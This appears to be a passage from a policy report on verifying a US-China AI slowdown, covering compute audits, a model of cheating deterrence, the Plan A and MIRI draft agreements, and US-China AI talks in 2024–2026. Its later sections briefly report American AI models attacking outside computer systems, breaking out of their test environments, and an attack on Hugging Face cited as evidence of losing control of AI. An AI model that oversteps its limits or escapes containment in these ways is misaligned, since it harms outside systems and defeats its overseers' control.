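| Large data centres | Satellite images, heat, electricity use | Smaller sites |
| What declared chips are doing | Slower links between chips, repeating some of the work | Training disguised as ordinary use |
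| Research | Interviews, auditors inside companies, whistleblowers | Small teams and research done by AI |

Checking what the chips are doing is technically the hardest part of a data-centre audit. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could slow the links between chips enough to hinder training while still allowing inference. Operators would also declare the jobs they run, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to check the results. Even a small sample can be enough. If inspectors rerun 1 percent of all jobs and a cheater hides a training run in 500 of them, the chance that inspectors rerun none of those 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent.

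Size largely determines whether anyone would find an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one a tenth that size. They are unsure whether agencies could find 1,000 chips, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

### What is hard to see

A country could break the agreement at a site too small to find, long before it could train a frontier model there. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass that limit in about 12 days. The same chips would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of large American models in 2025.

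Better algorithms make small sites more dangerous. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, 1,000 chips could do work that would take about 240,000 today. Satellites can't detect algorithms, and one person can carry them across a border. The best way to find secret research may be to monitor the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

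AI systems that do research weaken this approach. Scher and colleagues focused their 2025 draft on training because it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence just by running. A year later, OpenAI's agents were doing more work than its human researchers. A data centre that runs only approved models could now do a lot of forbidden research, so inspectors would have to examine what the models were working on. That would expose far more of a company's secrets than counting its chips.

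*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies this conflict between transparency and security as a general problem, along with the difficulty of proving a negative. A single discovery can prove cheating, but a country could still have a secret site after any number of clean inspections.

### How long a country has to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much time a country would have to respond to a secret breach. Suppose both countries pause, and the one that is behind, the follower, secretly resumes. The catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader's response has to take effect before then, so the response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

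The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, for example through published papers or theft. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. It therefore slows as the follower gets closer, and the follower must cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If diffusion is at first u times as fast as the follower's own research, and the follower had been keeping pace with the leader, then at constant research speed

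catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion has a u of 4, which makes the ratio about 2. If it is six months behind, it needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, gives a similar result. A follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and inferred the 81 percent from them, so that figure is not a measurement of how China learns from American developers.

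The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute. By month 24, its catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months, even though neither country's AI has advanced.

Monitoring then has to work faster, which costs more. In Gan's main example, an agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1.0, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If monitors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time reaches

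(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

If monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of f times a month, the chance of exposing it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−fw). Halving the window doubles the rate needed for the same chance of exposure. Monitoring costs each country 27f, and each will pay at most 1.5, its gain from avoiding a race. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than 1.5.

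| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. That date follows from illustrative inputs rather than estimates and does not predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In the calibration, a follower that cheats through a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The breach would be decisive only if the follower could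 use its lead while it was ahead, perhaps in a cyberattack.

A 32 percent chance of catching a cheater may deter a government that calculates like this, but it would not reassure a nervous one, because cheating would still go undetected 68 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 90 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

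### What moves the deadline

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
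| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the agreement more valuable without making cheating safer. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more, so verification technology is worth investing in even before negotiations begin. With cheap monitoring, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, the end of the period the example can cover. After that, the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

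Economic pressure can also lengthen the window. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion from the leader raises it to 14.9 months. In this calibration, better protection against theft and copying adds more time than either limit on the follower's own research, because the follower learns so much from the leader.

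Chips matter more if the follower relies less on diffusion. Gan's follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, while China has about a sixth of America's compute. If Chinese developers used that compute as productively as American ones, the follower in Gan's closest case would catch up in 7.6 months, and the agreement would hold only until month 2.5. If China had about a fourteenth of America's compute, close to the twelvefold gap that Rhodium Group projects for 2027 under strict enforcement, the follower in the closest case would catch up in 9.1 months, and the agreement would hold until month 8. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

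Chip controls give the United States more time to discover and answer a breach, which is a better argument for them than the hope that they will push China into signing. But China is most likely to accept terms that stop both countries at the same level, and those terms would remove the extra time because a cheater would move ahead immediately. Fairer terms therefore make both countries depend more on good monitoring. Whether an agreement between equals holds also depends on how large a secret lead must become before it is decisive. In Gan's example, no such agreement holds if six months of full-speed progress is enough. If it takes 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4.

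### Whether automatic penalties would act in time

Gan assumes that a country answers cheating by restarting its own development, but a country that fears AI may not want to. In the scenario behind the calibration, a race ends in catastrophe about 80 percent of the time. At that risk, the leader would not want to restart until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. Trade penalties would punish the cheater without adding to the danger from AI, so a threat to impose them might be easier to believe.

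They could also strengthen a threat to restart. Suppose a cheater that monitors catch in time loses L through trade penalties and also faces a renewed race. In Gan's example, the chance of catching it would then have to reach only

0.7 / (2.2 + L)

If L is 0.5, which is a third of what each country gains from the agreement, the required chance falls from 32 to 26 percent and the agreement holds until about month 25. If L is 1, it holds until about month 30. This extension of the example assumes that the penalties are certain to follow and cost the country imposing them nothing.

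Penalties have to work mainly by deterring cheating, because they would do little to stop a secret programme already under way. Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating takes, on average, nearly half the window to find the cheaters it catches in time. That leaves about six months to respond at the start of the pause and three at month 24. If an embargo then stopped all new chips for three months, the cheater would still have about 71 percent of the compute it had expected, and under the square-root rule its research would run at 84 percent of the expected speed. Withdrawing rented compute would work faster, but a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to rely on its rival's data centres.

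Automatic penalties save time by removing the need for a new decision. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included such a mechanism, called snapback. After about five weeks of consultation, a party could complain to the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's friends on the council could not veto the return of sanctions, because the vote was on continuing the relief. The procedure took about two months, and in Gan's example a delay of that length cuts the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9.

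Politics caused a much longer delay. Iran began openly exceeding its uranium limits in 2019, but Britain, France and Germany did not trigger snapback until August 2025. The opposite problem had arisen in 2018, when the United States reimposed its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. An automatic clause does not make governments willing to use it, nor does it protect a country that complies if its partner abandons the agreement.

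Automatic trade penalties could begin fast enough, within days, if they were triggered by a plain fact, such as a refusal to admit inspectors or a missing chip register. If the accusation were secret research, someone would still have to judge the evidence, which might come from spies and might be wrong.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how a US-China slowdown might unfold. It recommends a course of action called Plan A but does not predict that governments will follow it. Vice President Vance read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios.

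In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, shortly before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how they would control the chips:

1. The two governments jointly supervise the few companies that design and make AI chips, which may sell only to licensed customers.
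2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the size and electricity use of data centres.
3. They move the chips into "whitesites", secure data centres that both countries can audit.

The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. Gan's formula for equal countries suggests why progress with hidden chips would be so slow. If a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, a secret programme with 1.5 percent of a full programme's compute would need nearly 12 years to gain it with a fixed stock of chips, and about 38 months even if the stock doubled every six months. Accounting for chips therefore helps far more than watching whether the other country's models seem to be improving.

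That calculation leaves out better algorithms, whose development Plan A would try to slow. The plan would also require AI research to be public, so that neither side could hide a breakthrough. In the discussion below the announcement, one reader wanted to restrict the spread of new ideas instead. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it. A drawback of openness is that everyone else would learn of the algorithm too.

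The 98.5 percent estimate is also only as reliable as the inspections. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists essential systems that do not exist and core work that is behind schedule or has not begun. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. The project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it remains substantially uncertain about covert programmes.

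It nevertheless puts the chance that a secret programme would win below 10 percent in this scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret programme failed. Inspections can address this objection only if they also show that China is slowing down.

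Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than the agreement lasts in any of Gan's examples. But Gan's cheater uses a whole national programme, while Plan A is meant to leave a cheater with only a small hidden one. For the pause to last, the other 98.5 percent of the chips would have to stay under real supervision for all five years. Alexander expects such agreements to break down eventually, as American-Russian nuclear limits did, and gives this as a reason to use the time quickly.

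### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has proposed a stricter agreement. The November 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, has no end date and could last for decades. Besides banning the largest training runs, it would require advance approval for runs above 10²² operations. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned.

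The draft would also let the two governments cap annual production of AI chips. A cap would address the cause of Gan's shrinking window, because a follower does not get faster at catching up if its compute stops growing. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which admits international nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement for AI chips.

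Enforcement starts with a complaint. The accused country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council can order a surprise inspection, and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

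These deadlines are short, but both members must agree to every council decision, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block sanctions against itself. The draft contains no automatic trade penalties. Reversing the vote, as the Iran agreement did, would fix part of the problem, because penalties would then take effect unless both countries agreed to suspend them.

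If a country has credible evidence of a serious violation but cannot get the council to act, the draft permits it to take "Protective Actions" alone. These range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes. Except in emergencies, the country must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. Sanctions are therefore an early step towards force, which could make them more frightening than ordinary trade penalties. But a country that expects an attack also has a reason to hide its programme better or finish it sooner.

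A country may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

The draft leaves out two stronger options. Each country could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. An expiring licence would be a much faster automatic penalty than a tariff because it would take away compute directly. But it would not affect hidden chips made without the licence check, and each government would have to let its rival shut down computers that its own economy depended on.

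## What US-China talks on AI have produced

Since 2024, the American and Chinese governments have agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that they need a channel for AI emergencies. They have not agreed to anything that would slow AI development. The best evidence of what they agreed to is the readouts, or accounts, that each government publishes after a meeting. If a promise appears in only one government's readout, the other may not feel bound by it.

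### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, a month after Washington tightened its chip controls. Diplomats met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in China Daily, reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that it led to no joint statement, shared project or new rules.

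In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Geneva meeting stalled. They want each country to pair senior officials with technical experts in future talks and to keep export controls off the agenda. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the talks as "modest".

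The clearest agreement of the period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that a human must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China to match it. The agreement is not binding, includes no inspections, and covers only the final decision. AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or advise the people deciding how to respond. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

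The Lima statement shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on AI during an economic fight. About two weeks after it, Washington issued new chip controls, and Beijing answered by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The two had also made a joint announcement on climate change in 2014 and the hacking deal in 2015, so China Focus exaggerates in saying that they had not gone as far on any other common problem since about 2009.

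### Beijing, May 2026

Official AI talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda because American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two countries to work out how to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". Even this narrow goal would be hard for Chinese developers to meet, because they tend to release models that anyone can download.

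Beijing instead hoped to use the visit to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). Chinese experts had also been calling for AI talks for months. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that in January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for the official dialogue to be revived, and that in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

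Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda. The two governments gave different accounts of other parts of the visit. The White House reported agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not confirm agreement on either, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

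### What analysts expected from the September visit

Xi was due in Washington in late September, and by then several American AI models had attacked outside computer systems. Analysts disagreed about whether this would be enough to bring the two governments together.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the two countries can hold talks about slowing AI development without trusting each other, because self-interest is enough. The Communist Party's main goal is to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Party leaders probably believe they can control Chinese developers. They have more reason to fear an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors, so they should want to know how Washington plans to prevent that.

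The argument gives Beijing a good reason to ask about American AI but a less convincing one to restrain its own companies, since on this account Beijing thinks it already controls them.

Most other forecasts were lower. Kevin Allison, one of the CEPA fellows whose comments Lewis and colleagues collected, expected at best "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". He thought the two sides meant different things by risk, because Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party. His colleague Emily Otto saw common ground on control, since either country would try frantically to stop an AI that was improving itself in a disastrous direction.

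Leicht and Singer, at Carnegie, stressed that nobody had yet settled how to check that a developer was keeping to a slower pace, and Singer called the science of verification "nascent". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that each country needs institutions that can evaluate models, define dangerous thresholds and speak with enough authority to keep an agreement going. It predicts a set of narrow measures, emerging over at least one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is similarly cautious but does not rule out a slowdown.

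Public statements from both governments were also discouraging. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Within a week, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering. Bessent's remark could mean that Washington would pause if China did, in which case the obstacle is trust. It could also be an excuse, and only a real offer to Beijing would show which.

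### The September state visit

The two governments first discussed AI during trade negotiations. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative in New York for economic talks, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The US wanted to cooperate against AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information. On 23 September, the two governments extended their trade truce by two months. When the presidents met the next day, Trump also wanted Chinese help with Iran, and Xi wanted an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026).

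During the visit, the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both commitments appear in the Chinese list of results, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

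The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list refers to AI throughout. The American fact sheet mentions continuing work to return Chinese rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", which the Chinese list omits. Washington was therefore still asking Beijing to relax its strongest economic pressure while the two discussed AI.

The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks, which give a rough measure of how far the governments went.

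| Proposed result | What the governments announced |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | An agreement to create a channel for AI incidents |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November |
| A joint declaration that safety research should be public | Nothing |
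| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | Separate accounts that do not mention pacing |

Allison's forecast was almost exactly right. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the modest steps still mattered, because working groups can stop disputes from escalating. Their view is compatible with García Herrero's gloomier verdict on the summit, since a working group can prevent a crisis without slowing anyone's research.

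### What the incident channel could do

Some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments would also have to learn of an incident quickly, which depends on their AI companies reporting it, and each would have to answer when the other called. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

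The channel could still help with a slowdown indirectly. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, says that a good way to influence China is "to honestly show what we're observing". She considers the attack on Hugging Face the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. If the Americans explained that attack in detail, Chinese officials might see losing control of AI as a greater danger and find a joint pause more attractive. But Washington would have to disclose a serious failure by an American company, and Beijing would have to believe the warning was sincere.

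### The suspicion of containment

Before Xi's visit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls further, Asia Times (2026) reported. In his talks with Trump, Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). After the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked the United States to treat Chinese companies fairly, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

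China's state broadcaster turned the suspicion into two demands in a post widely read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. It said the talks should separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and that any rules should bind American companies as well as Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress considers the second demand largely met. By its account, Washington had already kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, without restricting Chinese open models.

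The first demand is harder to meet, because the same model can both threaten security and compete commercially. Washington could justify almost any chip control as a safety measure, while Beijing could reject almost any safety measure as an attempt to contain China. Agreement on a short list of dangerous abilities would help, but it would not settle who may buy the chips.

Analysts also disagree about whether chip controls should be part of any deal. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Paul Triolo warns that attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Neither the Chinese list nor the American account of the September AI agreements mentions trading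 looser chip controls for a safety pact.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November, Washington issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through third countries. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting at which Trump asked China to "do more for our farmers". *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had called for cooperation on AI as Trump arrived.

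The main American claim about AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, they extended the Lima promise beyond nuclear weapons.

The Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), contains no such agreement. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It describes Trump as wanting more cooperation on "super intelligence", so each leader kept his own term. The only new joint commitment in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The readout does not mention the AI dialogue session that the September list had scheduled for that month.

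Beijing may accept the military pledge and simply have left it out. But Bessent described the pledge once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major military actions". Both navies have ships' guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The broader version would forbid this, while the narrower one probably would not. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. For now, the pledge is weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima statement.

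Bessent reported a "robust discussion" of trade but no specific results. He also said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the military pledge.

### Whether any agreement limits development

None of these agreements limits how large a model either country may train, how fast it may improve its models or when it may release them. The nuclear and military promises restrict how governments use AI. The incident channel would help the two governments respond after an incident, and the dialogue commits them only to talk. The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did bind developers, but Washington imposed them alone, and they applied to releasing models rather than to research.

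Measures like the incident channel are easier to agree on because each side gives up little and the American lead stays the same. Each government also has reason to carry them out alone, since it has little to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war by mistake. A limit on development could change who wins the race, and it would be dangerous to accept without a way to detect violations. Agreement on measures like the incident channel is therefore weak evidence that Beijing or Washington would accept such a limit.

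### Why the timing cannot show that pressure worked

| Meeting | What the two governments agreed on AI | Trade and chip measures around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | The United States announces tariff increases the same day |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | New American chip controls and a Chinese minerals ban follow about two weeks later |
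| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks | The trade truce is in force, and Nvidia may sell China its H200 chip |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The truce is extended, with a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A military pledge, by the American account only | The United States tightens chip rules three days earlier; China extends its minerals suspension five days later |

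The timing of the talks doesn't show whether economic pressure brought them about. A supporter of pressure could argue that years of chip controls brought China to the table, and a critic could answer that the talks resumed only after Washington had agreed to a truce and let Nvidia sell China better chips.

Part of the problem is that Trump and Xi now meet so often. Every day between the Beijing summit in May and the one planned for mid-December is within ten weeks of one of their meetings. Any tariff, chip rule or mineral licence issued in that time will therefore fall close to a summit, whether or not it influenced anything. The same officials also handle both trade and AI, so they announce unrelated results together.

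Other causes also contributed. Between the May and September summits, American models broke out of their test environments, which gave both governments a reason to want an emergency channel regardless of any tariff changes. Chinese experts had asked for official talks before Trump's visit. Xi also wants calm relations with Washington before the Party congress in 2027.

Decisions are also not always announced in the order they were made. In late November, shortly after Trump pressed Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, China extended its minerals suspension and a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection, and former CIA official Dennis Wilder thinks Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang returned.

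Better evidence of leverage would be a case in which Washington asked for something on AI, threatened to penalize China for refusing, and then got a concession that China had no other good reason to make. The 2015 hacking deal comes close, because Beijing sent a negotiator after the Obama administration signalled that sanctions were coming. Nobody has reported a similar threat behind the incident channel or the Lima statement, but a successful private threat might leave no trace, so pressure may still have played a part.

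The same caution applies to Triolo's warning that tighter controls make safety talks harder. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after a major chip rule, which counts against the strongest version of his view. The meeting produced less on AI than the three-day state visit in September, which is consistent with his warning, but a one-hour meeting on the edge of a larger summit would probably have produced less anyway.

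The meeting between Trump and Xi due in Miami in mid-December will be just as hard to interpret. The truce runs out on 10 January, and an American investigation that could bring new tariffs is due to finish by the end of the year. Another agreement on AI would therefore come in the middle of bargaining over trade, and its timing alone would not show whether Washington got it by making concessions or applying pressure, or would have got it anyway.
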